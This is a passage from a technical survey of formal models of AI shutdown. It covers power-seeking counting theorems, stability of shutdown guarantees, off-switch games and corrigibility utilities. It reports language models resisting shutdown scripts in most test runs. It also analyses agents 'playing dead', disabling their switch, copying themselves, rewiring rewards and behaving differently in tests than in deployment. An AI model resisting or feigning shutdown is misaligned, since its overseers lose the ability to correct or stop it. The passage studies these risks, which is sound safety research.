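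After shutdown, the world may keep changing for a while and then settle into a single state. For example, an unpumped tank that floods with probability 0.1 per step and never dries out is certain to flood eventually. The vector d_off is then 1 for the state (off, flooded), and the result on one-state loops applies unchanged, since the running robot can stay in (on, dry). The long-run average gives no weight to the dry steps before the flood, but all of the discounted value of being off, 5.26 at γ = 0.9, comes from those steps.

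Other worlds never settle into a single state. Suppose that a flooded tank drains by itself with probability 0.3 per step, while a dry one still floods with probability 0.1. In the long run the unpumped tank is dry 75% of the time and flooded 25%, so d_off has the entries 0.75 and 0.25. Permuting the states only reorders these entries and cannot produce a single 1, so no permutation maps shutdown onto a one-state loop. The result on one-state loops no longer applies, because it requires such a loop on the shutdown side.

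That result is a special case of the theorem on larger sets, whose premises are less strict. Let D′ be the set that contains only d_off, and let D contain the long-run frequencies of every policy that keeps the agent running. The theorem then has two premises:

- Exchanging some pairs of states must turn d_off into a member of D.
- The vectors in D and D′ must share no states with any other vector that could be uniquely optimal.

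The second premise holds automatically, because D and D′ together contain everything the agent can do. The first holds if the robot can stand idle while it is on, and the tank then behaves exactly as it does when the robot is off. Swapping (on, dry) with (off, dry) and (on, flooded) with (off, flooded) then turns one set of frequencies into the other. In that case, at least half of the permutations with a clear preference still favour avoiding shutdown.

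The first premise also holds when the only thing that keeps changing is something the agent never influences. Suppose the weather alternates between calm and stormy, with each lasting half the time, and the tank stays flooded once it has flooded. With the robot off, the tank is flooded in calm weather half the time and in stormy weather the other half. With the robot pumping, the tank is dry instead, with the same split between calm and stormy weather. The numbers match, so one vector is a permutation of the other.

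Return to the tank that drains by itself, and suppose that the robot pumps whenever it is on. The running robot has only one long-run outcome, (on, dry), and the first premise fails. So does the conclusion. Three states matter in the long run, and the two sets of rewards below give opposite majorities:

| Rewards for (on, dry), (off, dry) and (off, flooded), in any order | Permutations that favour running | Permutations that favour shutdown |
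|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 10 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 0, 9 and 10 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Running is always best if (on, dry) has the highest reward and never best if it has the lowest. If (on, dry) has the middle reward, being off averages either 7.5 or 2.5 per step, depending on which off state has the reward of 10. Both averages are between 1 and 9, so shutdown is best when the middle reward is 1 and running is best when it is 9. This means that neither running nor shutdown is best for most permutations of every reward function.

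At least as many permutations of the rewards again favour running as favour shutdown if the agent can hold the world still in at least as many states as the world visits in the long run after shutdown. Being off yields an average of the rewards in those off states, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Suppose shutdown is best under some reward function, and we exchange the rewards of the off states with those of an equal number of running loops. The agent can then stay in a loop that gives the highest of the old off rewards, while being off yields an average of old running rewards, all of which are lower. This exchange pairs every permutation that favours shutdown with a different one that favours running, even though d_off is not a permutation of any loop. If the robot can also keep the tank flooded indefinitely, and the rewards of the four states are 0, 1, 9 and 10 in any order, running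 is best in 20 of the 24 permutations.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They note that "irregular stochasticity" in an environment can make it hard to satisfy the premise about matching frequencies, and they call for work on sets that are "almost similar". A world that changes after shutdown in a way the running agent cannot reproduce is an example of this problem.

### A terminal state against recurrent states

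A count over all permutations includes reward functions that no training process would produce. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting to agents that do not act optimally. The extension applies to any decision procedure that is retargetable, which roughly means that permuting its rewards can change its choice. Krakovna and Kramar use this extension to restrict the count to goals that fit an agent's training.

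A reward function is training-compatible if the trained agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal under that function. In the video game CoinRun, for example, training levels always have a coin at the far end, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end fit the training equally well. If someone moves the coin, an agent that has learned to reach the end runs past it. Training places no limit on the rewards of states that the agent never visited.

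Krakovna and Kramar put the trained agent in a new state from which it can reach none of its training states. One action leads to the off state, which the agent visits once, and the others lead elsewhere. No reward is negative. Some of the other states are recurrent, which means that under some policy the agent is certain to return to them again and again. The expected discounted number of visits to such a state is

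N = Σ_{t≥1} γ^(t−1) P(S_t = s_rec).

The proof swaps the rewards of two states. Suppose that shutdown is optimal, that the off state has reward r_off and that a recurrent state has reward r_rec. The agent receives r_off once if it shuts down, or r_rec about N times if it stays in the recurrent state, so r_off must be at least N·r_rec. If N is above 1, r_off is the larger reward. After the swap, the agent receives the larger reward N times in the recurrent state and the smaller one only once by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer optimal. With n recurrent states for which N exceeds 1, these swaps turn each reward function that makes shutdown optimal into n others that do not, and no two of the original functions produce the same one. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible reward functions, or at least 90% when there are nine such recurrent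 states.

The discount factor determines which recurrent states count. Suppose the agent first reaches a state on the tenth step and then returns every ten steps. At γ = 0.9, N is about 0.59, so a single reward for shutdown is worth more than all the visits together, and the exchange may fail. N reaches the threshold of 1 at a discount factor of about 0.93, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 9.6. As γ approaches 1, N grows without limit for every recurrent state, so all of them eventually count.

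The exchange relies on the off state giving its reward only once. If it gave the reward at every step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, its N would be 1/(1 − γ), the highest any state can have. For a state that the agent visits on every second step from the first, the exchange would then work only if the off state's reward before the exchange was more than 1 + γ times that state's reward, or nearly twice as large when γ is close to 1. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, the same state qualifies at any positive discount factor.

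Their requirement that no reward be negative matters for the same reason. Suppose γ is 0.9, the off state has reward −1, and the agent could instead stay forever in a loop with reward −2 at each step. Ignoring the one-step delay common to both, shutdown is worth −1 and the loop −20. Exchanging the two rewards makes shutdown worth −2 and the loop −10, so shutdown is still best. As in the model of Martin and colleagues, subtracting a constant from all rewards can make an agent seek shutdown, because the agent loses the constant once if it shuts down and at every step if it continues.

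If the world goes on after shutdown, the assumption that shutdown yields a single reward fails. While the robot is off, the self-draining tank keeps flooding and draining, so both off states are recurrent and the agent is choosing between two sets of recurrent states. Swapping one pair of rewards is no longer enough to derive the fraction n/(n + 1).

### Objections to the counting arguments

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument. One is that their argument concerns shutdown avoidance, whereas the case for existential risk needs agents that would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. This objection does not affect the result about shutdown itself.

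Thorstad's Dreamland thought experiment raises another objection. It replaces the single off state with a large network of states. The agent can never leave the network, but it can move from any state in it to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most permutations favour going in. Thorstad then poses a dilemma. If agents would go in, people could remove the threat by building a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead realise that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, and the argument that agents avoid the single off state also fails.

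One could reply that Dreamland is not a shutdown region. It satisfies persistence but not inertness, because the agent still chooses where to go next. The agent is running in a confined place, like the robot that is labelled off but can still close a valve. If a fixed law K moved the agent around Dreamland instead, the agent would have only one vector of long-run frequencies there and no choices to count in the theorem.

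This reply does not justify counting in general. Suppose that an inert Dreamland has eight states, which the agent visits equally often, and that there are two one-state loops outside. If one of the ten states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, Dreamland is best in eight of the ten cases, because the agent will pass through the rewarded state there and can never reach it if it stays outside. If one state has a reward of −1 instead, staying outside is best in eight cases and the other two are ties. Which option is best more often therefore depends on the type of reward function and on how finely the modeller divides the off states, and neither is a fact about the agent's motives.

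Thorstad's remaining objection to Turner and colleagues is that an agent maximises the values it has, not permutations of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a permuted counterpart with those values swapped, but this does not mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of bad permutations but hardly makes the person more dangerous.

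Turner and colleagues concede some of this. They weight every permutation equally, but note that some are more likely than others because designers try to specify good reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which discusses the same theorems, likewise finds that results that make substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support. It argues that such results predict more about agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

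Krakovna and Kramar's restriction to training-compatible goals partly answers this objection, but Thorstad rejects their assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any of those goals. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and comes across an unattended albino snake. If training placed no limits on behaviour in new situations, that person could just as easily steal the snake as leave it. He thinks current systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and that an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in one setting will probably do so in similar ones.

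Krakovna and Kramar list the equal probabilities among the assumptions they hope future work will relax. If instead each reward function that favours shutdown is at most c times as likely as each of its n partners, the probability that the agent has learned to favour shutdown is at most c/(n + c). With nine recurrent states (n = 9), this limit is 10% for c = 1, 50% for c = 9 and 90% for c = 81. Training that generalises well could make c very large, and the theorem would then place almost no limit on how likely the agent is to accept shutdown. In an environment with thousands of recurrent states, however, c would have to be in the thousands for the limit to reach even 50%.

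Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) with thirteen language models. Partway through a list of maths problems, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A count of reward functions does not predict the large drop in the two OpenAI models, because the instruction did not change how many outcomes were available to them. But the experiment gives only limited support to Thorstad's optimism about generalisation, since three of the most capable models usually resisted without the instruction and Grok 4 mostly resisted even with it.

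## Shutdown as a set of safe states that cannot be left

An agent that shuts down reliably in tests may stop doing so when people deploy it in a slightly different environment. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna ask when a proof that an agent shuts down in one MDP carries over to a similar MDP. They model shutdown with a safe set, S_safe, which may contain any number of states, rather than with a single terminal state. The only formal requirement is persistence, meaning that an agent that enters the set never leaves it.

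The modeller decides which states belong to the set. It may contain states in which the agent has switched itself off, handed control to people for the rest of the run or taken some other irreversible action. A stricter set may include only states in which the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment, or without creating subagents on remote machines. Under the five-minute rule, every state has to record when the agent shut down. An agent that switches off after six minutes remains outside the safe set forever, although it is just as inactive as one that took four. The death state of Martin and colleagues is a safe set with one member.

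Gunter and colleagues describe the safe states informally as those in which people have complete control over the agent, but their definition includes neither inertness nor a law K for the world. The tank robot that can still close a valve while "off" is in a safe set by this definition, and so is an agent in Thorstad's Dreamland.

### (N, ε)-safety

A policy is ε-optimal if its value from every state is less than ε below the best possible. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe set within N steps on average, whatever state the agent starts in. The definition covers all ε-optimal policies because a designer may not know which of them a capable agent will follow.

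Suppose that the tank robot can press its own switch at any step, that the switch takes effect at the next step, and that the world then freezes with the tank dry. Pressing at once is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, and never pressing is worth 6. A robot that presses with probability q at each step obtains

V = (0.6 + 9q)/(0.1 + 0.9q).

For ε = 1, V must exceed 8.6, so q must be above 0.206, and the robot is off within five steps on average. The model is therefore (5, 1)-safe. For ε = 3, q can be as low as 0.02, and the average time rises to 51 steps. Once ε reaches 3.6, the definition allows policies that press the switch arbitrarily rarely, so no N bounds the average time to shutdown.

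The definition doesn't restrict what happens inside the safe set, but whether the model counts as safe depends on it. If the unpumped tank floods with probability 0.1 per step, being off is worth only 5.26, the best policy never presses the switch, and the model is not (N, ε)-safe for any N and ε. If the "off" robot can close the valve, being off is worth 10 and the model is (5, 1)-safe again. The definition therefore classifies a robot that keeps control of the tank the same way as a robot in a frozen world.

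Gunter and colleagues point out that their definition is also easy to satisfy in a way that helps nobody. A modeller can take any MDP and add to every transition a chance of 1/N that the agent drops into the safe set. The expected time until this happens is

Σ_k k · (1/N)(1 − 1/N)^(k−1) = N,

so every policy reaches the safe set within N steps on average. For a large N the change to the MDP is tiny. An agent with a 1% chance of dying at each step is (100, ε)-safe for every ε, even if it spends its life fighting off the people who want to turn it off. The shutdown has nothing to do with a button or with anyone's request.

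The same problem arises without the artificial chance of death. An agent may resist every attempt to switch it off and still count as safe if it eventually shuts down, possibly too late. Gunter and colleagues suggest extending their results to a stricter condition, shutdown instructability, which requires the agent to shut down whenever people ask it to.

### The bisimulation metric

To say that two MDPs are similar, one needs a way to compare their states. In an MDP, two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. Merging bisimilar states gives a smaller MDP with the same optimal values. However, the probabilities have to match exactly, and in practice they are usually estimates. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004,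 therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = max_a { c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W_d(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) }.

The first term compares the immediate rewards for an action a, and the second compares the distributions of the next state. W_d is the Kantorovich or "earth mover's" distance. Moving an amount q of probability from state u to state v adds q · d(u, v), and W_d is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. If action a leads to state u with certainty from s₁, and from s₂ leads to u with probability 0.9 and to v with probability 0.1, W_d is 0.1 · d(u, v). The action with the largest difference determines the distance between s₁ and s₂.

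Since d appears on both sides, the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that can follow them. Ferns and colleagues prove that the equation has a smallest solution, which is 0 exactly when the two states are bisimilar. The positive weights c_R and c_T add up to 1, and c_T is at least γ. A natural choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do all distances, and a state that earns r at every step is at distance r from a null state.

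Ferns and colleagues also prove that c_R |V*(s₁) − V*(s₂)| is at most d(s₁, s₂). With γ = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1, two states at a distance of 0.01 have optimal values that differ by at most 0.1. States with similar optimal values are not necessarily close under d, because two states can have equal values for different reasons.

The same formula works for states from two different MDPs, with rewards and transition probabilities taken from each. To measure the distance between the MDPs, Gunter and colleagues match every state with its closest counterpart in the other MDP and take the largest of these distances. One drawback is that the result depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in an MDP can produce one that is far from the original, although the same policies are optimal in both.

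### The stability theorem

Suppose that an MDP M is (N, ε)-safe. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is a number η between 0 and 1, which depends on M, such that another MDP M′ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if two conditions hold:

- The distance between M and M′ is less than η.
- The safe set of M′ is isolated, which means that every state in it is more than √η away from every state outside it.

The guarantee for M′ is slightly weaker because the agent may take one step longer and has to be within ε/2 of optimal instead of ε. A smaller η can bring these numbers arbitrarily close to N and ε.

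The proof first merges the bisimilar states of M, which leaves the longest expected time to the safe set unchanged. If η is small enough, every state of M′ then has exactly one counterpart in the merged model. A policy that is ε/2-optimal in M′ is ε-optimal when carried over to M, where it reaches the safe set within N steps on average.

We still need to show that the same policy cannot take much longer in M′. The argument uses isolation, which means that every state outside the safe set is more than √η away from every state in it. Moving an amount q of probability across that gap adds more than q√η to the transport cost. The two models are so close that the total transport cost is only about η, so q is at most about √η. Switching to M′ can therefore shift only a small amount of probability from the safe set to states outside it.

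The metric compares rewards and transitions but ignores which states the modeller has labelled safe. The theorem therefore also needs the implicit premise that the safe states of M′ are the counterparts of those of M. Otherwise a modeller could leave the MDP unchanged and declare its safe set empty, which would make the set trivially isolated but impossible for any agent to reach.

Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted changes may be extremely small. Suppose that the slowest acceptable policy has a probability of 0.01 of entering the safe set at each step, so that N = 100. If this probability falls by just 0.0001, the average time exceeds 101 steps. The proof bounds changes in probability by √η, so ruling out such a fall would require an η of roughly 10⁻⁸. Checking the condition also takes a lot of computation, since the worst-case running time for computing the distances between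 two MDPs with n states each grows somewhat faster than n⁵.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is close to optimal for a known reward function. Gunter and colleagues consider this realistic only in constrained settings such as chess or the board game Diplomacy. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has learned a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. The known goal doesn't have to be a good one, though. For example, the theorem can start from an agent that shuts down early merely because it discounts the future heavily.

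### Playing dead

The theorem is false without isolation. Gunter and colleagues prove this with a state that is almost indistinguishable from being off. They compare it to "playing dead", which digital organisms have done in evolution experiments, and cite a collection of anecdotes, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

The construction starts with an MDP whose only safe state is a null state. It adds a state s_pd, in which the agent has one special action. This action earns a reward of δ and returns the agent to a working state with probability δ. Otherwise the agent remains in s_pd. All other actions earn nothing and leave it there. Every transition that used to lead to the null state now leads to s_pd.

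A robot that makes one delivery, worth 1, and then switches off reaches the safe set after one step. If s_pd replaces the off state, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the best policy uses the special action, waits 1,000 steps on average, makes another delivery, plays dead again and repeats this cycle forever. The value of s_pd is only about 0.019, compared with 0 for the off state. The distance between s_pd and the null state is about 0.0019, which is also the distance between the two models. This distance approaches 0 as δ does, but the expected time to the safe set is infinite for every positive δ.

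Isolation rules out this example by a wide margin. For two models 0.0019 apart, it requires the null state to be more than √0.0019, or about 0.044, from every other state.

This result arises partly because the example redirects the transitions so that no path leads to the real off state, and even an agent that wanted to shut down could not. Optimality explains only why the robot comes back. A policy that waits in s_pd forever without using the special action loses just 0.019, so it is also ε-optimal for any ε above 0.019. Such a robot is harmless in practice, but the definition treats it the same as one that returns.

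The example also shows why a model can be badly wrong if persistence holds only approximately. If an off state keeps the agent with probability 1 − δ at each step, the chance that the agent has stayed off throughout t steps is (1 − δ)ᵗ. At δ = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Discounting hides the problem, because at γ = 0.9 the agent turning back on 1,000 steps from now hardly affects the value. The delivery robot is off more than 99.9% of the time, and its occasional deliveries may not matter. But another agent could need only one active step to disable its switch or copy itself to another machine.

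A distance without discounting distinguishes a permanent off state from one that can restart. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices, and label every state. States with different labels are at distance 1. For two states with the same label, the distance is the probability that their futures ever show different labels, when their random moves are paired to make this as unlikely as possible. If the labels are "on" and "off", a permanent off state and one that restarts with probability δ at each step are at distance 0 when δ is 0, and at distance 1 when δ is positive, however small.

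Fatmi and colleagues determine exactly when such jumps can occur. Two bisimilar states stay close under all sufficiently small changes in the probabilities if and only if their random moves can be paired so that both processes are certain to end up in the same state. Two separate off states that each lead only to themselves fail this test, because processes that start in them never meet. Fatmi and colleagues conclude that merging bisimilar states can be dangerous when the probabilities come from data. For example, if a machine has stayed off for 10,000 steps, a restart probability of 0.0003 per step is still compatible with the record at the 95% confidence level. With that probability, the machine would restart after about 3,300 steps on average.

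An alternative to isolation is to assume that small changes never make an impossible transition possible. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which studies MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, makes such an assumption, called constant support, to prove continuity. Constant support rules out any new transition out of the off state, however unlikely, but justifying it for a real machine would require showing that restarting is strictly impossible.

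### Isolation in a world that keeps moving

Gunter and colleagues mention that a safe set can be a single terminal state, and they use one in their counterexample. The calculations below are not in their paper. They apply the isolation condition to a safe set that has a different off state for each condition of the world.

Suppose an unpumped tank floods with probability 0.1 per step, and a running robot can either pump or stand idle. The tank is dry in both of the states being compared, but the robot is off in one and on in the other. If the running robot idles, the reward and the chance of a flood are the same as when it is off. If it pumps, its reward is 0.6 instead of 1, and the tank stays dry. At γ = 0.9, the distance between the states is about 0.49. This distance comes entirely from the pumping action, since the states differ only in what the robot can still do. If the pump were broken,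 the distance would be 0, even though the robot would still be on in one state and off in the other.

The metric takes the maximum over actions, so it counts actions that a sensible agent would never take. Suppose the pump is broken and the robot can now do nothing except smash a nearby garden, which would lower its reward. The optimal values with the robot on and off are then equal, but the distance is still positive, because isolation depends on what the agent is able to do, whatever its motives.

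Suppose that the tank has flooded for good and that whether the robot pumps or idles makes no difference, even to the reward. The flooded states with the robot on and off are then bisimilar and at distance 0, so the safe set is not isolated, however similar the two models are. A single situation in which the robot's actions have no effect is enough to make the theorem inapplicable. The modeller could add the flooded state with the idle robot to the safe set, which would remain absorbing because the tank never dries out, but the set would then include a state in which nobody has switched the robot off.

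This remedy fails if the flooded tank drains with probability 0.01 per step, because the running robot can pump again once the tank is dry. The state with the tank flooded and the robot on is then outside the safe set, but within about 0.083 of the state with the tank flooded and the robot off. It resembles s_pd in that the agent can do nothing for a long time and later regains control, but here the cause is the weather and no deception is involved. The theorem applies only if √η is below 0.083, so the two models could differ by no more than about 0.007.

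A null state makes isolation much easier to achieve, but partly for the wrong reason, because it leaves out rewards that have nothing to do with the robot. Suppose a garden yields a reward of 1 at every step and the robot cannot affect this or anything else. The reward is 1 per step while the robot is on and 0 in the null state, so the two states are at the maximum distance of 1. If the garden goes on growing after shutdown and the model includes this, the distance is 0.

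### Fixed policies

Gunter and colleagues prove a second theorem for language models, which have a fixed policy that need not be optimal for any reward function. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, the model can produce. A state combines an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the model's input internally, with facts about the world that the model cannot see. Safety is now the probability that the model ever reaches the safe set, so reaching it no longer has to be certain.

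The size of a change to the environment is the sum of all changes in the transition probabilities plus a term for the shifts in the embeddings. This second term is larger if the model's output reacts strongly to small shifts. For sufficiently small changes, the probability of reaching the safe set falls by at most

(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · |S_safe|

times the size of the change. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states outside the safe set from which the agent can still reach it, and is close to 1 if the agent tends to linger there. With a single safe state and λ = 0.9, the factor is 110, so a change of 0.001 costs at most 11 percentage points. With λ = 0.99 the factor is 10,100, and the bound no longer rules anything out for a change of that size. The theorem limits only decreases. A tiny change can raise the probability abruptly, for instance by opening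 a route to the safe set from a state that had none.

The theorem concerns only whether the agent reaches a safe state, so a modeller can merge all the safe states into one before applying it without affecting the answer. The factor |S_safe| therefore need not penalise a detailed description of the world after shutdown. Redirecting the agent from the off state to a lookalike changes the transition probabilities by a large amount, even if the two states are nearly bisimilar, so playing dead is not a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the agent stays off. If it became possible to leave the safe set, an agent that entered it and left again would still count as having reached it.

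The bound is useful only if the inputs in testing and deployment have similar embeddings. Gunter and colleagues expect this similarity to be harder to achieve as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use and will represent the two differently. However, developers can detect this by measuring the embeddings.

A language model's record of complying with shutdown requests on one set of programming tasks can be a poor guide to its behaviour on another. *ShutdownMod* recently inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and tested seven language models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of requests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, but with 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Fable 5 complied with every request on Terminal-Bench 2 when it could check a signature to see who had sent it. In separate runs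 without a signature or any means of checking, it failed to comply with 23%. These results do not contradict the theorem, since nobody has shown that the settings are close enough for its bound to apply.

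## Shutdown in an off-switch game with many rounds

People usually have a reason for pressing an off switch, and that reason may be based on information the agent lacks. Neither a terminal state nor a safe set represents this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a game between a person and a robot that tries to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what that utility is.

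### One decision by a person

The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth U_a to the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

The person knows U_a, while the robot only has a probability distribution over it. A rational person allows the action if U_a is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Compared with the better of the other two moves, waiting therefore gains

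Δ = E[max(U_a, 0)] − max(E[U_a], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Such a robot wants to keep its switch working and has no incentive to press it itself.

Suppose the tank floods with probability 0.05 or 0.1 per step when nobody pumps. The owners know which, but the robot considers the two equally likely. Running is worth 6 in both cases, while being off is worth 6.90 at the lower probability and 5.26 at the higher, so the value of running relative to being off is −0.90 or +0.74. On average, acting at once is worth −0.08 and waiting is worth 0.37, because the owners stop the robot only if the probability is 0.05.

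Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the utility of being off to 0 "without loss of generality", and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does the same. This is harmless as long as U_a measures the difference between acting and being off, as in the tank example. If the modeller replaced the world after shutdown with a null state, running would be worth 6 more than being off in both cases, so the owners would never press the switch and the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

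The result also depends on the person choosing well. If the robot is certain that an action is worth 10 but expects the person to press by mistake 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.5, so the robot bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

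Δ = σ² E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U_a, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If a random event such as a lightning strike triggered the switch, π′ would be 0 and waiting would never be worthwhile.

Asking must also not itself reduce the owners' payoff. Freedman and Gleave showed in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that this assumption is necessary. If a question itself reduced the payoff of the tank's owners by more than 0.37, the robot would switch itself off instead of asking.

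Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the game as a one-shot problem and leave longer sequences to future work. They point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U_a. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself whether to shut down. That plan takes more than one step, so the game can't represent it.

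### A person who sees only part of the situation

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The person and the AI assistant each observe part of a hidden state S, and both receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and being off is worth 0 in all of them. Running the code is worth:

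| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses the switch half the time, even though the user is rational and the two share the same payoff.

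Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the person without loss if its observations add nothing to what the person has observed. If instead the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these cases, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, does not always make the assistant defer more often and can make it defer less.

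Like the original game, this one ends once the players have decided about the switch. Each payoff has to sum up everything that follows, so a crash lowers the payoff by 5 whether the computer stays broken for an hour or a month. The value u_o(S) could be the value of a world that keeps changing after shutdown, but the game would not specify how that world changes. We can predict the players' choices without this rule because nobody can change S before the decision, so the average of u_o(S) is the same whatever they do. In a game with many rounds, the agent's earlier actions affect the state in which it shuts down, so this average depends on its policy.

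*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to an environment with many states, with the off-switch game as a one-step special case. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the off-switch game to several agents. The version in Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) comes closest to describing a lasting shutdown.

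### Five utilities with fixed priorities

Nayebi objects that an agent that learns what people want from their behaviour has an incentive to manipulate the evidence, for example by drugging people so that they report being satisfied. Nayebi's agent therefore doesn't rely on uncertainty. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, or "heads":

- U₁ is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
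- U₂ subtracts any change in the probability that the off switch works.
- U₃ is +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ is a penalty for impact on the world.
- U₅ is the utility of the task, between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ fall steeply enough that the lower heads can't outweigh deference (U₁). For example, with B = 1, the weights 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting alone then gains 2 × 8 = 16 on deference and loses at most 13 on the other heads (8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task). The agent therefore always waits in the one-round game, even if the person is irrational.

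In the file-deletion game, always waiting yields a payoff of only 1, but Nayebi also lets the assistant send messages. If the assistant truthfully tells the user which code it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Over T rounds the agent maximises the discounted sum of these weighted totals. Suppose its learned estimate of each round's total is wrong by at most ε_model, and its policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl. The theorem for many rounds bounds the probability that it ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty by

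(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · C · (1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ^−(T−1)),

where C shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. With no errors, the bound is 0. The theorem also bounds the loss of human control and gives a condition under which people end up better off than if they had shut the agent down at once.

### The null state in the impossibility result

Nayebi motivates the five heads with a proof that no single reward function can guarantee all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata in every environment of a certain kind. The proof treats "off" as a null state with reward 0, so an agent whose expected reward from running is positive does not shut down.

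If the world went on after shutdown, this step could fail. The tank robot, for instance, would accept the switch at a flood risk of 0.05.

The impossibility result still holds after this change because it also assumes that the agent can take an action called REWIRE, which permanently replaces its rewards with a number more than twice as large as any real one. Even if being off earned the largest real reward at every step, rewiring would be worth more than twice as much. The agent therefore rewires and neglects its task, which violates one of the desiderata.

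The weighted sum of the five heads is also a single number per round, so separating the heads does not by itself protect the agent from REWIRE. The many-round theorem assumes that every round's total stays within a fixed bound that the weights determine, which rules out a REWIRE action that yields a higher total.

### A test that a broken switch passes

In the one-round game, Nayebi's 2025 version defines the shutdown region as the set of all states that an OFF command leads to:

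S_sd = {f(S, OFF), f(S, wait, OFF) for every state S}.

The function f gives the next state. The first entry is the result when the agent switches itself off, and the second is the result when it waits and the person replies OFF. The switch counts as functional in state S if f(S, wait, OFF) lies in S_sd.

By this definition the switch is functional in every state. Suppose someone has cut the wire from the tank robot's switch. The owners press the switch, and the robot keeps pumping. An OFF command has now led to the state "pumping with a cut wire", so that state belongs to the shutdown region and the broken switch passes the test. U₂ is 0 whatever the agent does, even if it cuts the wire itself. Nayebi calls the region's states absorbing, but requiring this would not be enough to repair the test, because a region that contains every state is also absorbing.

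The one-round theorem still holds, because U₁ alone is enough to make the agent wait and α₂ doesn't appear in the conditions on the weights. But its claim about preserving access to the switch has no content unless the states in the region also disable the agent.

The 2026 workshop version makes this change. It splits the state into an environment and a status, S = (S_env, q), and defines the shutdown region as every state with q = OFF. It also requires that

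f((S_env, OFF), a, h) = (S′_env, OFF)

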